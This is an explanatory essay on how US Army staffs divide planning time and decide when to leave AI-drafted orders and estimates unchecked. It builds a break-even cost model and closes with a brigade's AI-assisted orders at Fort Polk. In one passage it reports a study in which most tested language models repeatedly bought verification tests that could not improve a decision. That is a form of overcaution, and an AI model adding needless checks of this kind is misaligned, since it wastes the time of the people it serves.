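# Planning Deadlines and the Decision to Leave AI Staff Work Unchecked

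## How a staff divides its planning time and where checking fits

A military staff is the group of officers and enlisted specialists who help a commander plan and control operations. In the US Army, every headquarters from battalion (several hundred soldiers) upward has one. Its sections cover fields such as personnel, intelligence, operations and supply, and an executive officer or chief of staff coordinates them. The sections mostly produce documents, which are called staff products. These include assessments, timelines, map overlays, briefing slides and, at the end of planning, the order that assigns subordinate units their tasks.

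Officers have begun to hand parts of this writing to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model can write a plausible supply assessment in seconds, but the assessment may contain errors that take a person time to find. A staff on a deadline must take that time from other planning or from the units below, which need it to prepare. Leaving a product unchecked is sometimes a reasonable risk and sometimes overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. Overreliance becomes systematic when a staff keeps skipping checks that would have been worth the time. Judging a particular case requires knowing something about how a staff spends its hours.

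### The seven steps and the staff estimate

The Army's standard method for turning a mission into an order is the military decision-making process (MDMP). The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a working manual with the designation ATP 5-0.2-1, divides it into seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission. The staff gathers maps and orders, updates its own figures, works out how much time it has and sends subordinate units a first warning order.
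2. Mission analysis. The staff studies the order from the headquarters above, the enemy, the terrain and its own resources, and defines the problem.
3. Course of action development. Planners sketch one or more courses of action, meaning candidate plans.
4. Course of action analysis. Officers wargame each candidate, talking it through move by move against the enemy's likely reactions.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff weighs the candidates against set criteria.
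6. Course of action approval. The commander chooses.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order, sends it out and hands it to the officers who will run the operation.

Each staff section contributes a staff estimate to this process, assessing the situation, resources, risks and options in its own field. Sections update these estimates throughout an operation, so they are usually called running estimates. *First 100 days XO/S-3 Handbook*, a guide by Stermer, Perez and Robinson for new battalion executive officers and operations officers, describes running estimates as an aid that informs and refines the commander's understanding. An error in an estimate can therefore distort that understanding.

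The U.S. Army guide gives an example of the reasoning in an estimate. A brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand, so it can maneuver for only another 24 hours. The supply section should therefore request 400,000 more gallons and recommend a limit of advance, a line beyond which units will not go, in case the fuel does not arrive. A drafter, human or machine, can get the fact, the deduction or the recommendation wrong.

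### What models draft and what verification takes

Language models already play a part in several of the seven steps. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (From the Green Notebook, 2025) advises mid-career officers to have a model draft the initial problem statement, outline the mission analysis briefing, and turn rough ideas into slides or written orders. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the models have also been used in staff wargaming at the Command and General Staff College, the Army's school for majors. In a notice in their handbook, Stermer and colleagues state that they used GPT-based services for research and editing and that the content was reviewed for accuracy.

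AI appeals to planning staffs mostly because it could save time. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación* argues that the seven planning steps often take more hours than a fast-moving operation allows, so staffs consider too few of the actions that they or the enemy might take. Faster drafting could save some of those hours, but how many depends on how long the drafts take to verify.

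Verification means testing a product against sources, calculations or independent judgment before anyone uses it. Suppose a model had drafted the fuel estimate above. An officer verifying it would check the 200,000 gallons against the latest supply report and the length of the operation against the order from the headquarters above. The officer would also redo the arithmetic. If 200,000 gallons last 24 hours, the brigade burns about 8,300 gallons an hour, so another 400,000 would last 48 hours more, and the whole stock would last three days. If the higher order calls for a four-day operation, the request is about 200,000 gallons short. This calculation assumes a constant rate of consumption, which the officer should also question. The officer would then check that the estimate is consistent with other products. The limit of advance has to appear on the maneuver map, and the fuel convoy needs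 a slot in the movement schedule that does not conflict with another movement.

A staff has a specific reason to redo an AI system's calculations and map work. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, examined Donovan, a generative AI system for military users, and found it deficient in computational and geospatial reasoning. The finding covers one system at one date, and newer models may do better. But a staff in the field uses whatever system it has, and recomputing a fuel request takes minutes.

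The tests also differ in when a staff can do them. Anyone with the supply report can check a fuel figure as soon as it exists, but no one can check the fuel plan against the movement schedule until the schedule exists, or check the whole order for internal consistency until the order is written. Consistency testing therefore falls close to the deadline, when the staff is tired.

Tracing and recomputation miss some faults because nothing in the draft is false. Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who teaches tactics at the staff college, describes in *Planning* an airborne infantry battalion that planned a night attack with four companies on the same route. At the end of the rehearsal, one company commander asked which company would go first, and nobody had decided. Checking each sentence of the order against its source would not have revealed the gap. To notice it, a reader would have had to picture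 the four companies moving down the road, which takes longer and requires an experienced officer.

### One-third of the clock

Army doctrine limits a headquarters' planning time with the one-third/two-thirds rule. As the U.S. Army guide gives it, the commander plans with at most a third of the time before execution and leaves the rest to subordinate units, because every level below also has to plan and then rehearse, load and move. Planning time runs from when the headquarters receives its order to when it issues its own.

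The rule also appears in FM 5-0, the Army's main planning manual, and the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2023) repeats it from there. The Army issued a new edition of FM 5-0 in November 2024, and Army trainers still apply the rule. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on division planning in large-scale combat that cites the new edition, Harrell (2026) expects a division to follow the one-third/two-thirds split when publishing its order for a river crossing.

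If a mission is 72 hours from execution, for example, the headquarters gets 24 hours and its subordinates get 48. *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO* (Garlick and Devine, 2025) reports that trainers at the Joint Readiness Training Center recommend this same division to brigades over a three-day battle period.

The guide also describes an optional technique of reserving 25 percent of the total time for contingencies, slipped timelines or work on follow-on plans, then dividing the rest. With 72 hours, the reserve is 18 hours, the headquarters gets 18 and the subordinates get 36. A staff could instead take the reserve only from its own 24 hours. The headquarters would still have 18 hours to plan, but the reserve would be six hours and the subordinates would keep all 48. When the reserve comes from the total, 12 of its 18 hours come from the subordinates' share, unless the headquarters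 gives unused hours back.

A rule of thumb in the guide then gives half of the planning time to the steps through course of action development and half to the steps after it, with a finer division inside each half. The most natural reading groups approval with analysis and comparison, although the guide's layout leaves a little doubt.

| Steps | Share of planning time | Out of 24 hours | Out of 18 hours |
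|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission, mission analysis | 30–35% | 7.2–8.4 h | 5.4–6.3 h |
| Course of action development | 15–20% | 3.6–4.8 h | 2.7–3.6 h |
| Course of action analysis, comparison, approval | 30–35% | 7.2–8.4 h | 5.4–6.3 h |
| Orders production | 15–20% | 3.6–4.8 h | 2.7–3.6 h |

Pitts cites similar figures for the first half from the 2022 edition of FM 5-0: 30 percent for mission analysis and 20 percent for course of action development.

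This breakdown sets aside no time for review. A staff that wants to read the whole finished order before issuing it has to do so during orders production. In the 18-hour case, that leaves between 2 hours 42 minutes and 3 hours 36 minutes to write the order, assemble its annexes, review it and send it out. If the staff sets aside a quarter of that time for review, it has 40 to 54 minutes for the entire document, or about one percent of the 72 hours. It has less if approval shares the last block with orders production.

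Even these figures are generous, because they assume that people do nothing else. For staffs without dedicated planners, the U.S. Army guide suggests leaving three to four hours between steps so that officers can attend to current operations. The six gaps between the seven steps would then take 18 to 24 hours, which is the whole allotment. The schedule also has to move if the one-third point falls at two in the morning and the commander wants to brief the order in person, because the subordinate commanders need hours to travel there and back.

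Seventy-two hours is also a generous allowance. Garlick and Devine report that in warfighter exercises, the Army's large simulated battles for senior staffs, divisions often issue orders that drastically change a brigade's task less than twelve hours before execution. One-third of twelve hours is four hours, and the same percentages then leave 36 to 48 minutes for orders production. A quarter of that is 9 to 12 minutes. Garlick and Devine doubt that even the best brigade could issue a plan that fast on a real battlefield, with its units dispersed and its communications under attack.

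A company has even less time to plan. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning in a Time Constrained Environment* (Perez, 2025) works through the example of a mechanized infantry company that must move in three hours. Its captain gets one hour to plan, with five minutes to receive the mission and warn the platoons, twenty-five to make a tentative plan, twenty to complete it and ten to issue the order. The schedule sets aside no time for review, but it does include a kind of check. Just before the captain gives the order, the company's leaders spend a minute or two on a status update, so that anything misreported or misunderstood comes out while there is still time to adjust.

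More time does not guarantee a better-checked plan, either. Pitts watched another airborne battalion arrive at an exercise with an airfield-seizure plan that its staff had written weeks earlier. The staff had planned the parachute drop in detail, but for the airfield they had only drawn a route from the drop zones and circled the objective. In the review afterward, the same people produced something much better in fifteen minutes once someone asked about it, which no one had done in the weeks before the exercise.

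### Parallel planning and the critical path

In parallel planning, two or more levels of command plan the same operation at nearly the same time. If they planned one after another, subordinate units would sit idle for the first 24 of the 72 hours. Warning orders, which are short early notices, make this possible. According to the U.S. Army guide, the first one should contain at least the type of operation, its general location, an initial timeline, the mission and intent of the headquarters above, the general enemy situation, and any movement or reconnaissance that has to begin at once. Later warning orders add more information. In fast operations, Harrell recommends giving the first by voice and merging the second and third, so that brigades can start planning while the division is still finishing its order.

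In the company example, the captain names the formation in the five-minute radio message, and the platoons can start crew rehearsals while the captain is still looking at the map.

In parallel planning, the delay a check causes depends on which tasks have to wait for it. Some tasks must be done in sequence, since the staff cannot wargame a course of action that nobody has sketched, or write up one that the commander has not approved. The critical path is the sequence in which any delay also delays the order. An hour of checking on that path makes the order an hour late, but an hour of checking done while other officers continue the work on the path may not delay the order at all.

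Reading through the finished order is on the critical path, since it is the only step left before the staff issues the order. If a brigade in the 72-hour case (without the reserve) spends an extra hour on this, its battalions have 47 hours instead of 48. If each battalion keeps a third for its own planning, it loses 20 minutes and its companies lose the other 40. Every battalion and company then has less time for rehearsals, maintenance and sleep. Good warning orders reduce the loss, because a battalion that already knows most of the plan can still use the hour, but it must wait for the details that only the full order contains.

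A supply officer can recompute the fuel estimate during course of action development, while the operations section is working on sketches, and a correct estimate won't delay the order. The check takes half an hour that the officer would have spent on other work. If the estimate is wrong, the staff finds out before building a plan on it.

A gap in a plan is easier to fix the earlier it is found. According to Pitts, a gap causes no trouble if the commander spots it in the course of action briefing. It is inconvenient if it surfaces when subordinates brief back to the commander, and awkward at the rehearsal, though an amended order can still repair it. During execution, it is hard to repair. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an older Army handbook, likewise warns that early errors become more of a problem the longer planning goes on. Parallel planning makes early errors worse, because a wrong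 figure in a warning order spreads at once to every unit that has begun to plan from it. A model's draft of the first warning order may therefore deserve more scrutiny than its draft of a late annex, even though the warning order is only a few lines long.

This argument is weakest on staffing, because planning staffs are small. A check beside the critical path adds almost no delay only if the person doing it has no task on the path. Harrell notes that a division's plans cell has nine authorized positions, none of which covers protection or command and control. In a cell that small, the officer best able to check the fuel figure may also be the one the wargame cannot continue without, in which case the staff cannot use the slack in its schedule.

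In a division, the plans cell hands its plan to a separate cell, which refines it for the next fight. Harrell recommends doing this in a face-to-face briefing over a map, which takes about fifteen minutes. The receiving officers see the plan fresh and ask about things that its makers stopped noticing days ago. The handover has to happen anyway, so their questions add little delay. The briefing could therefore also be a good time to catch errors in a model's draft, provided that the receiving officers know which parts a model wrote.

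The wargame is the other built-in check, and it should be a much stronger one, since it and the adjacent steps get about a third of planning time. But Pitts writes that it tends to happen in the middle of the night, and that each section soon starts answering "no change" when its turn comes. The hours are scheduled as analysis, but very little testing happens. Pitts suggests that someone ask the section whether it is sure, then name a specific thing that might have changed.

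### Shortening the process

When even the one-third share is too long, commanders can shorten the MDMP or, for changes to an existing order during an operation, use the quicker rapid decision-making and synchronization process (RDSP). The U.S. Army guide lists five techniques for shortening the MDMP.

Limiting the number of courses of action saves the most time. In the extreme case, a small team develops only one, often from the commander's intuition, with variations to meet the most likely enemy plan. The commander wargames it mentally before the staff refines it. The guide reserves this for severe time shortages. Commanders can also take a bigger part in planning so that they can decide without waiting for a detailed briefing. The staff can plan in parallel with other headquarters as much as possible. Giving a spoken warning order now and a written one later saves more time than waiting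 an hour to send a written order. The staff can also plan jointly in real time with the headquarters above and the units below, and post liaison officers to the higher headquarters to send information back before the formal order arrives.

None of the five techniques permits a staff to stop checking its products, and the older *Military Decisionmaking Process* handbook rejects leaving out whole steps when time is short. The techniques do affect checking, though. A staff with a single course of action can't compare it with another, which is one way officers discover that an assumption behind a plan is false. A commander who decides without a detailed briefing also misses a discussion in which someone might have questioned a figure. Joint planning and liaison can make checking faster, because a subordinate who knows the ground, or an officer sitting in the higher headquarters, can correct in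 seconds a claim that the staff would otherwise have to trace through a long order.

A staff in a hurry will leave some things unchecked, and it helps if somebody chooses them on purpose. Whether skipping a particular check is worth the risk depends on how likely a serious error is and how much harm it would do. Perez advises leaders to keep every part of an order in their planning templates, even parts they seldom use, so that anything they leave out is at least a deliberate decision. The commander's initial guidance, as the U.S. Army sets it out, already has an entry for "things not to waste time on." A commander who is content to take a model's weather summary as it stands could list it there, and the rest of the staff would then know that nobody had checked it.

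## When skipping a check is a good bet

A commander who lists a product among the things not to waste time on is making a bet. Either the product contains no serious error, or the error will cost less than the time needed to find it. Officers usually judge this by feel. A short calculation can do the same job, and it shows which facts the judgment depends on. It compares the expected cost of checking with the expected cost of not checking, where expected cost means the average over many similar cases. It uses five quantities:

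- p is the chance that the product contains a serious error, meaning one that would change what some unit does.
- d is the chance that the check finds the error in time for the staff to fix it.
- L is the loss if the error gets through.
- t is the time the check takes.
- v is the value of an hour of that time, or what the hour would otherwise have achieved.

### The break-even error rate

If the staff skips the check, an error goes out with probability p and costs L, so the expected cost is p × L. If the staff checks, it spends v × t for certain. It may still suffer the loss as well, because a check misses an existing error with probability 1 − d. The expected cost of checking is therefore v × t + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

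p × d × L > v × t

The left side is the loss that the check averts on average. The right side is the opportunity cost of checking. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate:

break-even p = v × t / (d × L)

The check is worth doing only if serious errors are more common than this. A staff's procedures may still require a check that fails this test. Skipping it is then rational under-verification, which means checking less than the staff's standard requires because the skipped check would, on average, lose the staff more than it saves them.

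This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) gives the general form as the result with the information, minus the result without it, minus the cost of getting it, and credits Howard (1966) and DeGroot (1970). The decision-maker calculates this before acquiring the information. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) summarizes the classical theory, in which the value is the improvement in expected utility from observing a signal. Information that cannot change a decision therefore has no value. If a brigade can cross a river at only one bridge, checking a model's comparison of three bridges achieves nothing, however many errors the comparison contains. For the same reason, d counts only errors found in time to help with the order, not those an officer spots after the battalions have driven off.

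### Twenty minutes on a movement table

A movement table lists which unit uses which road and when. Suppose a language model has drafted one for a brigade with five battalions, and an officer could check it in 20 minutes just before the order goes out. The numbers are illustrative.

The check is on the critical path, so every battalion gets the order 20 minutes later. For five battalions, that adds up to 100 minutes, or 1.67 unit-hours, where a unit-hour is one hour of one battalion's time. The serious error here is two columns on the same road at the same time. Suppose the jam would delay each battalion by six hours, so L is 30 unit-hours. The officer would find four in five such conflicts, so d is 0.8.

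break-even p = 1.67 / (0.8 × 30) = 1.67 / 24 ≈ 7%

If one table in ten has such a conflict, the check prevents 2.4 unit-hours of delay on average and takes 1.67, so it saves the brigade 0.73 unit-hours, or about 44 minutes of one battalion's time. If one table in twenty has a conflict, the check prevents only 1.2 unit-hours of delay on average, which is 0.47 less than it takes.

At a 5 percent error rate, checking a hundred tables would take 167 unit-hours and prevent four of the five traffic jams, saving 120 unit-hours. A brigade that skips all the checks therefore saves 47 unit-hours overall, but it has five jams, and after each one an investigator could truthfully write that nobody had checked the table.

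The arithmetic treats a loss of 30 unit-hours as exactly thirty times as bad as a loss of one, which may be wrong for a jam. A brigade that arrives six hours late might miss the attack, while one that loses twenty minutes might lose only some sleep. A commander who sees it that way should enter a larger L. At 60 unit-hours, the break-even rate falls to 3.5 percent and the check is worth doing at both error rates.

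### False alarms and second chances

The simple test leaves out the work that follows when the officer raises a question. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system, and it includes the rework needed when the worker detects an error. In the movement example, the test can account for this work if L measures how much worse a jam is than fixing the table in time.

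A check can also cost time when nothing is wrong. Let f be the chance that the officer questions a sound table, and c the cost of finding out that it was sound. A false alarm can occur only if the table has no serious error, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × f × c. Adding this to the right side of the test and solving for p gives

break-even p = (v × t + f × c) / (d × L + f × c)

If the officer raises a false alarm over three sound tables in ten, and each one delays the order by another half hour, c is 2.5 unit-hours and f × c is 0.75. The break-even rate rises from 7 percent to nearly 10 percent. If a tired officer mistakenly changes a sound entry to a wrong one, c is larger still, because it then includes part of the delay from a jam.

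A rehearsal or briefing may still catch an error that gets past the officer. Let s be the chance of this and K the time lost to a repair at that stage. The average loss from letting the error through is then (1 − s) × L + s × K. Suppose the rehearsal catches half of the conflicts and fixing one then takes each battalion an hour, or 5 unit-hours in total. The average loss drops from 30 to 17.5 unit-hours. Without false alarms, the break-even error rate rises to about 12 percent, so a check that was worth doing at a 10 percent error rate no longer is.

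A staff could easily abuse this adjustment. The value of s has to reflect how likely the later event is to catch the errors that the present check would have found. In the late-night wargame that Pitts describes, where each section answers "no change," s is close to zero for most errors. Two people can also each skip a check because they are relying on the other. The operations officer skips the table because the battalions will study it at the rehearsal, and the battalions trust it at the rehearsal because it came from brigade. Each has set s at one-half, but the true value is zero. With a 10 percent error rate, at least one of them should have checked.

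### When the same check becomes cheap or expensive

The break-even rate depends heavily on who does the check and when. Suppose a junior officer with no task on the critical path checks the movement table while others are still writing the order. The battalions lose nothing, and the brigade loses only the other work the officer would have done in those 20 minutes. If an hour of that work is worth half a unit-hour, the brigade loses 0.17 unit-hours and the break-even rate is 0.7 percent, a tenth of the original figure. The officer should do the check, because few staffs could be confident that a drafter, human or machine, makes a serious mistake less than once in 140 tables.

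Near the deadline, the case for skipping a check gets stronger. An hour is worth more, because the battalions have already given up whatever they could spare and now lose rehearsals or maintenance. And d falls, since a correction may no longer reach everyone. If v triples, the 20-minute check uses up 5 unit-hours and the break-even error rate rises to 21 percent. If d also drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the break-even rate reaches 42 percent. The harm from delay can also jump, for instance when another twenty minutes would make the brigade miss its slot on a bridge. A check that finishes in time for the slot may do very little harm, but no plausible error rate would justify one that makes the brigade miss it.

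Even when an error could kill people, a check may not be worth making, because in a war the time spent checking may also lead to deaths. Battalions that lose rehearsal time fight worse, and an attack that starts late may meet an enemy who has had longer to dig in. Both sides of the test should therefore be measured in lives. Suppose a particular error would kill one person on average, and each lost unit-hour causes one death in a thousand cases. The 20-minute check then causes 0.00167 deaths on average, and break-even is about 0.2 percent. If each lost unit-hour causes one death in a hundred cases, break-even is about 2 percent. Both figures are well below the 7 percent for a traffic jam, so the staff should check far more readily. The second figure is ten times the first entirely because of what the battalions would have done with the time.

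### Which checks to do first

A staff usually has too little time to check all its products, so it can rank the checks by expected loss avoided per minute, p × d × L / t. The table ranks five checks on the same brigade's critical path, again using illustrative values, with losses in unit-hours.

| Check | Minutes | p | d | L | Loss avoided | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the fuel request | 5 | 10% | 0.9 | 40 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
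| Plot the grid references on a map | 10 | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Check the movement table | 20 | 10% | 0.8 | 30 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Reread the whole order | 40 | 20% | 0.3 | 30 | 1.8 | 0.045 |
| Check the weather summary | 5 | 5% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.009 |

Each minute of delay loses the five battalions a combined 0.083 unit-hours. The staff should work down the list until the figure in the last column falls below that, which means stopping after the movement table. These three checks take 35 minutes. If only 15 minutes are available, the staff should check the fuel request and the grid references. Checking the movement table would avert slightly more loss than checking the grid references, but it takes twice as long.

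Rereading the whole order comes fourth, although most people would think of it first. In the example, rereading takes a long time (forty minutes), and a hurried reader finds less than a third of the serious errors. It therefore ranks low even though the whole order is more likely than any single part to contain such an error. Rereading is worth even less once the staff has done the other checks and removed some of the errors the reader would have found.

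The ranking assumes each check is done in full or not at all, but most checks can be done in part. An officer checking a movement table can start with the junctions where two battalions share a road. Suppose that takes five minutes and finds half of all conflicts. It averts 1.5 unit-hours of loss, or 0.3 a minute. The remaining fifteen minutes raise the chance of finding a conflict from 0.5 to 0.8 and avert only another 0.9 unit-hours, or 0.06 a minute. That is less than the loss from each minute of delay, so the officer should stop after the junctions. If one table in ten is wrong, the full check is better than no check, but the short check is better than either.

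The short check breaks even at an error rate of just under 3 percent. At a 5 percent error rate, the brigade would lose by making the full check but gain by making the short one. So an officer who has worked out that a full check isn't worth making still has to consider whether five minutes of checking would be worthwhile.

### Checks that cost more than they inform

Some checks aren't worth making, however short they are. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, examined whether language models can tell when to verify a partner's work. They wrote 324 scenarios with exact probabilities and costs, which let them calculate the best decision at every point, and tested seven models on them. In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of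 these.

Six of the seven models repeatedly bought tests they did not need. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved a later decision. The others were somewhat informative, but not enough to justify their cost. One cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046. The opposite mistake was less common, though Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a useful test in 8 of the 42 scenarios that called for one. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

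Chu and Huang tested language models, so their results do not show that officers over-check. But if staff ask the model that wrote a draft which parts a person should verify, most of the models tested might return a list that is too long. Staff can also take a useful question from the benchmark and ask, before any check, what they would do differently if it found an error. If the supply convoy will leave with every tanker full regardless of the estimate, nobody needs to recompute the estimate to decide how much fuel to load.

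### Using a cheap check to ration an expensive one

A quick look can also help a staff decide whether a thorough check is worthwhile. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine a fast, unreliable test with a slow, reliable one. The fast test gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 80 percent of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, the best policy has two thresholds. The user accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and runs the slow test only on those in between.

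The thresholds come from the same kind of comparison as the break-even rate. In the movement table example, suppose that the 20-minute check never misses anything, that an undetected conflict loses 30 unit-hours more than rewriting the table in time, and that needlessly rewriting a sound table loses 4. After a quick look, the officer thinks the table is sound with probability w. The expected loss is (1 − w) × 30 unit-hours from accepting the table outright and w × 4 from discarding it, while the full check takes 1.67. The officer should accept the table if w is above about 94 percent, have someone rewrite it if w is below about 42 percent, and do the full check otherwise. Kiyani and colleagues control wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, which suits a staff because a road jam is a very different loss from a wasted hour of drafting.

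How much time this saves depends on how decisive the quick check is. A quick check that always returns "probably fine" may be perfectly calibrated and still save no time. Kiyani and colleagues tried their method on Sudoku puzzles, applying it to each digit that a language model proposed. Running the slow check every time solved 44.2 percent of puzzles, with 5.32 slow checks per puzzle. Their method solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 slow checks, 46 percent fewer. The quick check alone solved 33.6 percent. On the hardest mathematics problems they used, the quick check's scores were less decisive and saving time reduced accuracy more. Accuracy fell from 63.5 to 60 percent as slow checks per problem dropped from 2.8 to 2.

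*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extended the method to several cheap tests with different costs and strengths. The program learns from its past results which test to use, and it was cheaper and more accurate than the earlier method with either cheap test alone. The program also counts how many of the model's other answers to the same question agree with the one under review. A staff could copy this by having a model draft the movement table twice and comparing the drafts. Any difference means that at least one draft is wrong. Agreement gives the officer some reassurance, but the model may have made the same mistake twice.

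Both methods occasionally run the thorough test on an answer that the quick one has passed. Otherwise nobody would notice if the quick test had started passing bad answers. A staff could do the same by occasionally giving a full check to a table that looked fine.

### Complacency and the best rate of checking

Research on automation reached a similar position before language models existed. A person supervising a machine can't watch every instrument all the time, so engineers asked how often to look. Thomas Sheridan's 1970 paper *How often supervisor should sample* gave a procedure for finding the interval between looks that gives the highest payoff. Before each look, the procedure calculates how much that look would improve the supervisor's next adjustment.

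Accident reports often call an operator complacent for failing to notice something. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that monitoring is complacent only if it falls below the optimal rate. Even an operator who checks each instrument at the optimal rate will miss some signals, because some will appear while the operator is looking elsewhere. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as objecting that the label serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

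The brigade that skipped a hundred table checks at a 5 percent error rate had five jams but was not complacent, at least if the full check was its only option. A brigade that skipped them at a 10 percent error rate was complacent even if, by luck, it had no jams. An investigator can't tell from a single accident whether a brigade was complacent. The investigator also needs to know the error rate, the value of the time a check takes and what else the staff was doing.

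People do not find the best checking strategy on their own. In an experiment described in *Supervisory sampling and control*, a record in NASA's archive, participants predicted a randomly varying signal and were charged for each look at it. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) applied a cost model to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. In that model, unlike in the break-even test, the best rate of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so the optimum evidently varies with how a researcher defines the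 costs.

People weigh the effort of checking an AI's work against the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Earlier research had found that showing people an AI's explanation did not stop them from accepting its wrong answers, and some researchers blamed cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanation had taken about as much work as doing the task. When they made the mazes harder, so that an explanation saved more effort, explanations did reduce overreliance. Easier explanations reduced it further, and so did paying more for right answers.

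That is good news for anyone who wants officers to check more, since an AI tool that shows its sources and arithmetic would reduce t. But the maze solvers weighed their own effort against their own reward, whereas a staff officer gives up sleep to check a table and the battalions suffer the jam if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* separates the worker's payoff from the institution's for this reason. If an officer feels the full burden of the delay, because the commander is waiting, but only a third of the harm from the jam, the officer's personal break-even rate is 21 percent instead of 7. Between those two rates, the officer has good reason to skip a check that would benefit the brigade.

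Officers can also misjudge the error rate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) say reliance depends on how accurate people think the model is, how accurate they think they would be themselves, and what is at stake. They warn that people take polished writing as a sign of accuracy. A well-written order therefore lowers the reader's estimate of p even if it is no more accurate. They add that people short of time and attention may accept a model's output without properly verifying it. Under a deadline, the break-even test can justify skipping the check, but only if the officer's estimate of p is roughly right.

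### Deciding without good numbers

An officer deciding whether to skip a check doesn't know p, L or v. This is a serious objection to the approach, and better theory won't remove it. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which also covers when to pay for human review, starts by assuming that the AI system's error pattern is known, but concedes that in practice people generally have to estimate it from outputs they have verified. A staff that has just received a new model has no verified outputs to use.

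Rough estimates can mislead in either direction. *NH-CROP* (2026) studied a seller who sets prices for data without knowing the costs exactly and can pay to find out more. When the seller followed rules that tried to estimate the value of the extra information, it bought too much, and many of the purchases lost money. Some of the information was useful, but it was hard to tell which before paying for it. Even exact probabilities would not prevent every mistake. When Chu and Huang gave their models the correct probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones.

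The test works with rough numbers, however, because it depends only on whether p is above or below break-even. Many decisions come out the same under almost any assumptions, and one way to find them is to vary each input over a wide range and see how far the break-even rate moves. The next table does this for three of the checks, varying the value of time from half to double the original figure, the loss from a third to triple, and the chance of finding an error from 0.5 to 0.9. An officer off the critical path does the fuel check, so each hour of it counts as half a unit-hour.

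| Check | Lowest break-even p | Highest break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel request, 5 minutes, off the critical path | 0.02% | 1.25% |
| Movement table, 20 minutes, on the critical path | 1% | 67% |
| Weather summary, 5 minutes, on the critical path | 8% | The check never pays |

The officer should check the fuel estimate unless there is strong evidence that the model makes serious errors in no more than one estimate in eighty. Above that rate, the check is worth doing even under the assumptions least favorable to it. The staff should skip the weather check unless at least 8 percent of the summaries contain a serious error, and an error rate of 8 percent would justify it only under the assumptions most favorable to checking. This assumes that the weather matters little to the plan; for a parachute drop, L would be far larger.

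No one can say in general whether the full check of the movement table is worth doing, because its break-even rate runs from 1 to 67 percent. The decision depends on how bad the commander thinks a jam would be. In the original example, when there is a conflict, the check averts a loss about fourteen times the loss from checking. An officer who can't estimate a probability may still be able to say whether a model gets more than one table in fourteen badly wrong.

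A wrong decision about whether to check also does little harm when p is close to break-even. Checking a table at a 5 percent error rate wastes 28 minutes of one battalion's time on average. The larger losses occur far from break-even. For example, a staff that skips the check when three tables in ten are wrong gives up an average of five and a half unit-hours each time. Factory inspectors face the same problem with deliveries of parts. They can skip inspection if quality is steadily better than break-even, and they should inspect everything if it is steadily worse. If quality swings from one delivery to the next, it is worth sampling a few parts first. For a model whose tables are sometimes excellent and sometimes full of conflicts, the five-minute check of the road junctions serves as that sample. If the officer finds a conflict there, the remaining fifteen minutes of checking are probably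 worthwhile.

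## A brigade writes three orders with AI at Fort Polk

In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used language models to help write its orders during a large exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Visiting brigades there fight a resident opposing force known as Geronimo. In *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), three captains on the brigade staff, report that the staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. That pace kept the staff within the one-third/two-thirds rule. The captains are describing their own unit's work, and the Modern War Institute at West Point published their article as unofficial opinion.

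Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, discussed the same exercise with reporters in June. The Army's transcript, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), adds several timings to the captains' account.

### From a spoken plan to a draft order

The captains attach most importance to a drafting method that began with an officer talking. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and described a defensive operation from start to finish, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details from their own fields. A transcription tool recorded all twenty minutes. An AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders then worked from the transcript, and thirty minutes later the staff had a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade order.

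The tool formatted a plan that the officers had supplied. Such a draft is easier to check than one a model writes from a short prompt, because every task, place and time in it should appear in the transcript or the division's order. But the transcript can also be wrong. If the plans officer said "north" and meant "south," the draft could match the transcript and still send a company the wrong way.

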